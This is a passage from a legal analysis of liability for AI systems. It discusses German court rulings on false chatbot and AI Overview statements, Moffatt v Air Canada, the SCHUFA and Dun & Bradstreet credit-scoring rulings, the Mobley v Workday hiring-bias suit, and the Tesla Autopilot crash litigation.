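The lack of a damages clause in the AI Act does not settle the question, however. The vehicle rules had no such clause either, only a requirement for effective penalties similar to the one in the AI Act, and the Court of Justice still derived a right to compensation from them. Section 823(2) is one of the existing laws that the recitals leave in place, and it would have little purpose if it applied only to rules that already provide for damages. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice also held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor in the civil courts for breaching an EU regulation on grape quality, because such lawsuits help to make the rules effective.

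German courts will therefore probably treat at least the duties on data and human oversight as protective laws. The Court of Justice is less likely to require every member state to compensate people for breaches of these duties, as it did for diesel buyers. In *Schmitt*, it recognised that a rule protected individuals but left liability to national law. If it does so again, the candidate's chances of compensation will vary between countries.

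### Certification bodies for AI

The exam candidate would have no certifier to sue, because providers of education software assess their own systems, but a patient injured by a medical device might have one. Suppose the maker of a surgical robot trained its model almost entirely on scans of adults. A notified body approves the robot, which then injures a ten-year-old, and the maker goes bankrupt. The child's family would be in much the same position as the PIP patients.

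But their claim could be easier to prove. PIP hid the industrial silicone from its notified body, whereas the robot's technical documentation would describe the training data. If it listed 40,000 scans of adults and 12 of children for a robot intended for both, the notified body would have had evidence of a problem in its own files. Under *Schmitt*, a notified body must act on such evidence.

The AI Act also gives notified bodies more ways to check AI systems. They can ask for access to the training and test data and demand further tests, and they must carry out their own if they are not satisfied with the provider's. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced inspection at least once every five years. A certifier that did not use these powers would find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

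The Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. The insurance makes it more likely that a successful claimant will be paid, but it does not give anyone a right to sue. The medical device rules already required such insurance when TÜV Rheinland certified PIP, and the Court of Justice still left the certifier's liability to national law.

The place of the injury may therefore decide the case. Under the EU's general rule for cross-border torts, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. If a German body certified the robot and the operation took place in Lyon, the family could rely on the French rule on fault. If the operation took place in Cologne, they would have to show that the certifier had broken a protective law.

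## German rulings on false statements by AI

German judges have already ruled on cases in which an AI system told the public something false about a person or a company, though no court has decided whether a breach of the AI Act can lead to compensation. The claimants in the German cases relied on competition law or on the right to protect their reputation. In each case, the court had to decide whose statement the output was.

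Most of these claimants wanted a court order to stop the false statements. Claimants in Germany usually first send a warning letter asking the company to sign a promise not to repeat the statement, backed by a contractual penalty. If the company refuses, a court can ban the statement and threaten a fine if the company repeats it. The claimant does not have to prove fault to get this order, but it does not award compensation.

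### A clinic's chatbot and the invented titles

Aesthetify, a company that offers minor beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025, a user asked whether the two doctors who run the company, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes. When asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the rest of the website had never claimed that they had.

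A week later, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed, adding an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The company admitted the error but would not sign the promise or pay the €260 the association charged for the letter.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own misleading commercial practices, which section 5 of Germany's Unfair Competition Act forbids. Aesthetify had argued that no human decision was behind the answers because the chatbot worked autonomously. The court relied on a 2021 Bundesgerichtshof ruling that a website's operator was responsible for contracts the site automatically assembled from customers' entries, even though no employee had worked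 on them. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the website used text blocks written by people, while a chatbot may compose its own sentences, but they did not think this difference mattered. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit its answers, as the new filter proved.

Aesthetify also said that an outside firm had developed the chatbot and trained it only on texts from Aesthetify's website, and that these texts contained nothing false about the two doctors. The court did not have to check this because, as CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) explains, the company would be responsible even if the training data had been entirely correct. Under the Unfair Competition Act, a business is also responsible for its contractors.

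The company's other main defence was that it could not have foreseen the answers. It cited rulings under which an online marketplace is liable for its sellers' misconduct only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The court replied that those rulings concern misconduct by third parties, and a chatbot is not a third party. Aesthetify would have lost under them anyway, because patients can be expected to ask about a doctor's qualifications, wrong answers in healthcare can have serious consequences, and the company could easily have installed the filter before launch.

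The judges also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. The second reason is weak, because a company may use a chatbot simply to save on staff.

The court banned the three descriptions, and each culpable breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of the company's directors. Aesthetify must also pay the €260. The court allowed an appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof because the legal questions are new, and CMS listed the ruling as not final in June 2026. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December. The Hamm judges left open whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

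### Google's overview of a publishing house

In January 2026, when users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary above the search results. It said the shop was known for dubious business practices, described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

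The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form. A search eight days later still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

In LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich I granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May under sections 1004 and 823(1) of the German Civil Code, which protect a company's reputation as well as a person's. The court treated Google as a direct infringer, whose own conduct violates the right, rather than as a contributor to another's violation. Google's AI overview had its own wording and structure, and it contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the feature,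 and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

Google argued that users could check the overview by following the links. The judges compared them to people who only glance at a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

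Freedom of expression did not protect the overview either. German law strongly protects opinions, and some of the disputed sentences were opinions. But the judges gave this protection less weight because the text came from an algorithm and expressed no one's conviction, and because the opinions rested on false facts. Google had to show that seriously damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

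Google won on two points. The publishers had not shown that a claim about their work with a debt collector was false, and another statement they wanted banned did not appear in the overviews. Google must pay 80% of the court costs. Each further violation can cost it up to €250,000, and the ban is not limited to Germany.

The injunction is provisional. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that full proceedings can follow unless Google accepts the order as a final settlement. In June 2026, the news agency dpa reported in *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* that Google could still appeal. No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December.

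### Why Google could not use the protections for hosts and search engines

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts, which store content for their users, are often not liable for that content until somebody tells them about it. LG München I held that Google was not acting only as a host, because the overview was Google's own content. The court also pointed out that the Act allows judges to order even a genuine host to end a violation.

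Search engines have a similar protection under German case law. In 2018, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that Google has to act on a search result only after receiving a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. This is because a search engine cannot check every page it finds and usually has no contact with the authors, and people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges found that these reasons do not apply to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anybody, and people can use the search engine without overviews. People in Germany did so until Google introduced the feature there in March 2025, according to Xpert.Digital.

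Google also relied on a 2013 ruling about its autocomplete function, in which the Bundesgerichtshof held that Google generally has to check a suggested search term only once it knows of a possible violation. The Munich court considered overviews different because they provide answers rather than suggest questions.

The judges were also concerned that the publishers might otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had not made the accusations. If Google only had to remove obviously unlawful text, a company could do little about a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove.

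It is less clear whether Google is liable before anyone complains. The judges suggested that a duty to check the text might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, notes that the court did not impose a general duty to monitor. TCI Rechtsanwälte, however, interprets the judgment to mean that no prior complaint is needed. The firm suggests that one largely safe option for Google is to program the AI never to write anything negative about companies or people. But a user who asked about a suspicious email would then get no warning.

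That would be a serious loss, but Google could take a milder precaution. Before displaying an accusation, it could check whether at least one linked page makes the same accusation against the same company. This check would have stopped the disputed claims that the publisher was connected with the dubious firms. It would not stop every false claim, because a linked page can be wrong.

The court held that the AI Act did not apply to the claim because the provisions already in force only let the publishers complain to an authority and left their other legal remedies unaffected. The judges mentioned the Act's definition of a provider when they held Google responsible for the overview, but they did not discuss whether any of the Act's duties could count as a protective law under section 823(2).

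### A different view in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court took a very different view of AI search and rejected a perfume company's application for an interim injunction (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company objected that a search engine's AI Overview and AI Mode, a version that answers follow-up questions, listed cheap imitations of its perfumes when users asked for them. It argued that the operator was using its trade marks.

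Under the Court of Justice's case law, an online business uses a trade mark only if it controls that use and the mark appears as part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges did not think the search engine operator met these conditions. In their view, an average user understands an AI answer as a new format for search results that summarises other people's content. The operator provides the technology, but the answer's content depends on what others have published. A claim under competition law also failed, because a search engine does not compete with a perfume seller.

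The two rulings can partly be reconciled. The legal question in trade mark law is narrower than in the law on reputation. The Berlin answers summarised what was on the linked websites, whereas the Munich overview made connections that no source contained. A court could hold an operator responsible for what its AI adds but not for what it correctly repeats. The perfume company had also made clear that its case was not about the operator failing to act after a complaint.

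But the courts disagree about how people read AI answers and who controls them. Grünecker considers the Berlin approach more realistic, and sees support for it in the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat everything a model produces as written by its provider. The code is weak support because it covers transparency, not responsibility for false statements. Munich has the better argument on control, because although third parties write the web pages, the operator chooses the model and the instructions that turn them into an answer.

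### Rulings from Kiel, Hamburg and Aachen

The reasoning in these cases predates generative AI search. In February 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel ruled on a business information website whose software automatically collected notices from public registers and attached one to the wrong company. The website then reported that this company was to be deleted from the commercial register because it had no assets. The operator blamed the automated process. The court held the operator directly liable because it had deliberately chosen to publish information without human checks, and ordered it to stop.

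In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok had falsely posted from its own account on the social network X that the German campaign group Campact received public money. The court treated the post as a factual claim for which xAI was responsible, although an AI had written it. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, operators are liable if such false statements are publicly accessible, as Grok's post clearly was. An AI Overview is a less obvious case because the system writes a new text for each search, but the Munich court still banned the overviews in the publishers' case.

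The most serious accusations came before the Regional Court of Aachen. In late August 2026, a colleague told a former chief physician at a German university hospital about an answer that Google's AI Mode displayed for searches combining the doctor's name with the German word for "suspension from work". Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports that the answer described the doctor as a convicted sex offender who had harassed a secretary on a business trip, and mentioned a suspended sentence and a six-figure severance payment. Nobody had ever filed a criminal complaint against the doctor. The AI had apparently used reports about another former senior employee of the hospital, and the newspaper articles it linked to did not contain the doctor's name.

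The court banned the claims in an interim injunction, which Schebitz reported on 8 October. The case also shows that the links may not help readers much. A reader who opened the articles would have read about a real scandal at the right hospital, and might have assumed that the press had withheld the name, as it often does.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian case led to compensation, which goes further than an order to stop. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied later. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after the trip.

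In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means making a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate.

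The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy but, as in Munich, this did not help the company. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares and the rest for interest and fees.

The *Moffatt* decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that neither the Canadian nor the Hamm case involved a major incident or a top court, but identifies a possible trend towards holding companies in effect strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. That description overstates *Moffatt*, because the tribunal based its award on carelessness.

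### The business that presents the answer

Apart from Berlin, all these courts held the business that presented the output to the public responsible for it.

| Court | Business that presented the output | Who built the system | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, 2024 | Business information website | The website's operator | Judgment; no appeal ruling apparent |
| British Columbia, 2024 | Air Canada | Not examined | Award of damages |
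| Hamburg, 2025 | xAI | xAI | Interim injunction |
| Hamm, 2026 | Aesthetify | An outside firm, according to Aesthetify | Judgment, not final in June |
| Munich, 2026 | Google | Google | Interim injunction, not final in June |
| Aachen, 2026 | Google | Google | Interim injunction |

Whether the business had built or bought the system made no difference. The Munich court stressed that only Google could influence its algorithms. A clinic that had bought its chatbot lacked that exclusive control, so the Hamm court relied instead on the clinic's ability to give the chatbot instructions, filter its answers or switch it off. Almost every deployer can at least switch its chatbot off, so the Hamm reasoning could cover most businesses that use one.

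The principle in the Hamm judgment also applies outside medicine. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article on the risks for insurance intermediaries, concludes from the judgment that brokers must answer for what their chatbots tell customers. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, suggests that the principle may also extend to data protection and contract law, and expects Swiss courts to decide similarly under Swiss competition law.

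This is stricter than the AI Act. A chatbot that books beauty treatments is normally not a high-risk system, so the deployer duties in Article 26 do not apply. The Act now requires new chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but it does not require the answers to be true.

A warning that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to change the result by itself. TCI Rechtsanwälte reports that Google's overviews carry such a notice in small grey type at the end, and doubts that this is enough. A prominent notice at the top would help more, since the Munich judges noted that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable. But Aesthetify probably could not advertise with a false title even if a notice above it told patients to check.

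### What an order to stop leaves open

The German orders protect people from the same statement in future, but do not compensate them for the harm it has already done. If the Munich publisher lost subscribers because of the overview, it would have to sue separately for damages and prove its losses, that the overview caused them, and that Google was at least negligent. Google's slow response to the complaints could help prove negligence for the period after 2 February, but not for the first weeks.

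Patients of the beauty clinic may have a better chance of recovering damages. Since 2022, Germany's Unfair Competition Act has allowed consumers to claim damages if an intentional or negligent unfair practice led them to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. A patient who paid €400 for an injection because the chatbot called the doctor a specialist could try to recover the money. The Hamm court's remark that the company should have expected such answers would support the claim, but the patient would still have to show that they would not have bought the injection without the title.

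How courts will enforce these orders is also uncertain. Both Aesthetify and Google had changed the output before the judgment, but neither had signed a promise not to repeat the claims, so the courts still saw a risk of repetition. An AI system that writes each answer from scratch may repeat a banned claim in new words. The Hamm order allows a fine only if the company is at fault. If a filter blocks the word "specialist" but the chatbot calls Dr. Rick a "board-certified surgeon", a court would have to decide whether a careful company would have blocked that too.

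None of these rulings involved an injury, so they did not address the dispute over whether a chatbot's answer is information or a product. They also did not decide who pays when someone follows bad advice from a general chatbot. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a pending case of that kind, in which a 60-year-old Danish man is suing OpenAI because he allegedly stopped paying his rent on ChatGPT's advice and is now homeless. The argument that a business must answer for statements about its own services does not apply to his case, since ChatGPT was not describing anything OpenAI sells.

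### Whether the deployer can recover from its supplier

The Hamm court did not decide whether Aesthetify can recover its costs from the firm that Aesthetify said had built the chatbot, which was not a party to the case. A deployer in this position must rely mainly on its contract with the firm. The Product Liability Directive does not help because it compensates only natural persons, and the AI Act requires a written agreement with suppliers only for high-risk systems.

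Suppose a dental practice rents a chatbot from a software firm for €300 a month, and the chatbot falsely tells patients that public health insurance pays for whitening. A consumer association wins a court order against the practice, and the case costs the practice €9,000. To recover that money from the firm under German law, the practice would first have to show that the firm broke the contract. Showing this is fairly easy if the firm promised that the chatbot would answer only from the practice's own price list. It is much harder if the firm agreed only to provide access to a language model and warned in the contract that its answers could be wrong. Once the practice proves a breach, the firm has to show that it was not at fault.

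The firm will then argue that the practice contributed to the loss by never testing the chatbot with obvious questions. The Hamm judgment supports this argument, because the court expected the clinic to prevent foreseeable errors before launch. If a court divides the blame equally, the claim falls to €4,500. If the contract also limits the firm's liability to one year's fees, the practice receives only €3,600. German courts can strike out an unfair limit in standard terms even between businesses, and the practice would then receive €4,500.

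However, part of the Hamm judgment helps deployers. The judges thought it should have been obvious to Aesthetify or its contractor that the chatbot might invent an answer about the doctors' titles. A specialist software firm can hardly claim to know less about this risk than its customer. The judges' remark does not bind a supplier in a later lawsuit, but German procedure allows a defendant to formally notify its supplier of the first case. The supplier can then join the proceedings, but whether or not it does, it generally cannot dispute the main findings later.

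Aesthetify could have avoided the lawsuit by signing the promise and paying €260 when it received the first complaint. A supplier would probably refuse to pay for court proceedings that its customer could have avoided so cheaply. But a deployer that signs must pay a contractual penalty if it culpably lets the chatbot repeat the claim. A sensible deployer would therefore ask its supplier, before signing, to confirm in writing that the fix works and to cover the penalty if it does not.

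## Credit scores and hiring software

In the chatbot cases, nearly every court held the business that presented an AI answer responsible, regardless of who built the system. People who are turned down for a loan or a job likewise deal with a bank or an employer, which may know little about the score behind its refusal. The Court of Justice and a federal court in California have therefore also considered the responsibility of the company that supplies the score or the software. Neither court released the bank or employer from its own duties.

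### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the result to lenders as a score. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

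The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice about Article 22 of the GDPR, which, with a few exceptions, forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. It also affected people significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score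 is too low.

The Court wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would merely have prepared it and could ignore the safeguards in Article 22, so OQ could not have demanded an explanation from the agency. The bank might have owed her one, but banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that Germany's provision on scoring was a valid authorisation, because it regulated how businesses use a score, not how an agency calculates one. The Court of Justice left that question to them.

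### When a customer draws strongly on a score

The Court did not set a percentage above which a customer counts as drawing strongly on a score. Suppose a scoring firm rates job applicants from 0 to 100 on its own servers and sends the scores to two shop chains.

| | Applicants rejected with a score below 40 | Applicants rejected with a score of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First chain | 98% | 60% |
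| Second chain | 62% | 60% |

A low score nearly always ends an application at the first chain but makes hardly any difference at the second. On the Court's reasoning, the scoring firm therefore makes an automated decision about the first chain's applicants but not about the second's, even though it treats both groups the same way. A 98% rejection rate among low scorers would prove little by itself, because a chain that also rejected 98% of its high scorers would not be relying on the score.

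Involving a person at the customer's end does not necessarily change the result. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing had long been a concern. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a commentary on Law360, reads the judgment to mean that Article 22 applied even if bank staff were involved, because they followed the score in almost every case. The Court did not examine how the staff worked, but its reasoning supports this reading, because if calculating the score is itself the decision, a clerk's later refusal does not make that decision a human one.

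If the first chain's recruiters began to read every application and often invited people with low scores, the chain would no longer draw strongly on the score. A scoring firm therefore benefits only if its customers carry out a real review instead of just adding a signature.

### What explanation a person is owed

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. When CK tried to have the order enforced, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough.

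In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

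The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might explain that CK scored 48 when the phone company required 55, and that she would have scored 61 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then check whether the agency had the right address history and challenge the refusal if it did not. This would be less useful if the model combined hundreds of factors and twenty of them would have had to change to alter the outcome. However, the Court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

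Agencies often withhold explanations to protect trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule. A company that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's data. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert had wanted the agency to list the scores it calculated in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether it had used the same rule for everyone. A judge could examine such a list without passing it on to CK.

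The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so the GDPR will often replace it for fully automated decisions about a person. The GDPR also lets the person request an explanation from the company that calculated the score, not just from the deployer.

### An employer's software supplier as its agent

Workday, an American company, sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

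Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on that ground in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal discrimination laws that apply to employers define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held that an outside company can itself be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

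Like the Court of Justice, Lin was concerned about a gap in legal protection. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges when the employers using it do not. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as an agent.

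The use of software for screening made no difference to Lin. She cited an older case in which an appeal court held a benefits administrator liable because its life expectancy tables led to higher pensions for men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

The judge also said that if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, and neither is an email provider that delivers the rejections. According to the complaint, Workday's tools differed because they took part in deciding whom to reject and whom to recommend.

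### What the California court has decided so far

At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

| Issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether a software company can be liable as an employer's agent | The trial judge said yes in 2024, which does not bind other courts |
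| Whether Workday was in fact such an agent | Allowed to proceed, not proved |
| Whether its tools put protected groups at a disadvantage | Allowed to proceed, not proved |
| Whether Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed, because it does not find candidates for employers |
| Whether Workday discriminated intentionally | Dismissed, but Mobley may ask to add the claim again if new evidence emerges |
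| Whether older applicants can sue together | Allowed provisionally in 2025, and Workday wants this reversed |

The court addressed the last issue on 16 May 2025 in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The order allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim if they were at least forty, had applied through Workday since September 2020 and had not received a recommendation from its AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) pointed out that the bar for this step is low, and its only direct effect was to give applicants notice of the case. The court approved a plan for the notices on 2 December 2025, according to Charap and Houri's case summary (2023, since updated).

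In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the new claims that Mobley and the other plaintiffs had added. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using signs of illness, such as gaps in a CV. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications.

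More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to split it into individual cases and to reject nationwide classes for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

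That comparison weakens the inference that the software caused Mobley's many rejections. Most applications fail everywhere, but the software could still raise the rejection rate for older people. The plaintiffs need data to show this, and Workday says their expert did not analyse age. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the agent theory will survive, but few people could afford to test it in a lawsuit of their own.

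### Suppliers that cannot see how customers use a score

Both cases raise the objection that it is unfair that a supplier may have to answer for a decision when it does not know how much weight its customer gave the score and cannot make the customer read the application. In the example of the two shop chains, the scoring firm's legal position depends entirely on recruiters it has never met. Workday similarly argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data.

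According to the California court's 2025 order, Workday conceded that it can see which customers have enabled AI features. It also stores the applicants' data and can retrieve an applicant's score if the customer consents, and its contracts make an exception for court orders. The judge expected graduation years to show roughly how old most applicants were.

The judge also limited the group to people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. This excludes applicants whom the software filtered only by criteria the employer had chosen. Workday may still try to show that any disadvantage for older people came from the employers' preferences. The judge thought that evidence about how the system works can help settle that question for all the applicants together.

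In *SCHUFA*, the bank knows how much weight it gives the credit score, but only the agency knows how it calculated the score. Making only the bank responsible would leave the person being scored without an explanation of that calculation.

These answers are convincing for the contents of the score. Workday says it tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups, so it can evidently study its own scoring without watching every recruiter. The answers are less convincing for how customers use the score. The scoring firm could require both chains to report how often they reject people with low scores, and it could stop supplying a chain that refuses. But if the first chain reported 70% when the true figure was 98%, the scoring firm would still have made automated decisions without knowing it. A fair solution would be to hold the supplier responsible for the calculation either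 way, but have authorities consider its ignorance when they set a fine.

### Whether the supplier becomes the decision-maker under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a company's role does not depend on who makes the final decision. If an employer uses a vendor's hiring software, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer, even if the recruiter confirms every ranking without reading it. Confirming rankings unread would probably breach the employer's duty to ensure human oversight. The vendor could also be held accountable if the software's design encouraged this, for example with a button that rejected 200 people at once.

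The *SCHUFA* ruling would not normally make a hiring software vendor the decision-maker under data protection law. It concerned a score that one controller (a party that decides why and how to use personal data) passed to another. SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business, whereas a software vendor usually handles applicants' data on the employer's instructions. If the recruiter merely confirms the software's output, the employer has probably made the automated decision itself. The vendor's position would be closer to SCHUFA's if it pooled applicants' data from all its customers and decided for itself what makes a good candidate.

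The California approach would cover more vendors, because liability depends on which task the employer delegated, not on who controls the data. European courts could not simply adopt it, since it relies on the words "any agent" in American statutes. Under Germany's equal treatment law, for instance, an applicant claims compensation from the employer. Even in the United States, suing the vendor does not release the employer from liability. Lin said that employers cannot escape liability by delegating, and Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

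The AI Act's roles are less clear when the supplier runs the model and sends only a score. The firm that scores applicants for the shop chains is the provider of its system and, because it operates the system, probably also a deployer. The chains might argue that they are not deployers because they only receive scores and never operate the system.

If that argument succeeded, the AI Act would have a gap much like the one in *SCHUFA*. Its right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer takes based on a system's output. The chain would have taken the decision without being a deployer, and the scoring firm would be a deployer that had produced only the output. A court could follow *SCHUFA* and treat the score as the decision, but the Act's wording makes this harder because it distinguishes a system's output from the decision based on it. A court could more simply hold that a chain which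 orders scores and acts on them is also using the system. Both companies would then have a deployer's duties, each for the part it controls.

Treating the supplier as a decision-maker can also help a person recover money. Suppose a bank refuses someone a €20,000 loan because of a low score, and the person borrows elsewhere at 9% interest instead of 5%, paying about €800 more in the first year. Unlike product liability law, the GDPR's right to compensation covers such a loss. The borrower could claim the €800 from the agency if it had no legal basis for its automated decision. The borrower would still have to prove that the breach caused the loss, which would be difficult if a careful bank employee would also have refused the loan.

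## Tesla's Autopilot and factory robots

A driver-assistance system or factory robot acts by itself while a person is supposed to watch and step in, whereas a hiring tool produces a score and leaves the rejection to a recruiter. If the person watching doesn't step in, a court has to decide how much the machine's design is to blame. A Florida jury divided the blame by percentage in 2025. In robot cases, American judges have also had to distinguish between the robot's maker, the employer and the integrator, which combines robots into a working production line.

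### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

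McGee settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused their offer to settle for $60 million.

The plaintiffs' experts said the car should have had three features. Geofencing would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, like the one where McGee crashed. A camera would have checked whether the driver was watching the road, whereas the car only monitored hands on the wheel. Automatic braking would also have reacted to objects outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) disputed all three points in a motion after the trial, and also disputed the claim that it had not warned drivers adequately.

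The plaintiffs' lawyers used Tesla's marketing as evidence for these claims. They argued that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead, and they quoted Elon Musk's statements about what self-driving cars would soon be able to do. Such evidence matters because, under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a driver who has heard that a car can almost drive itself will expect more from it.

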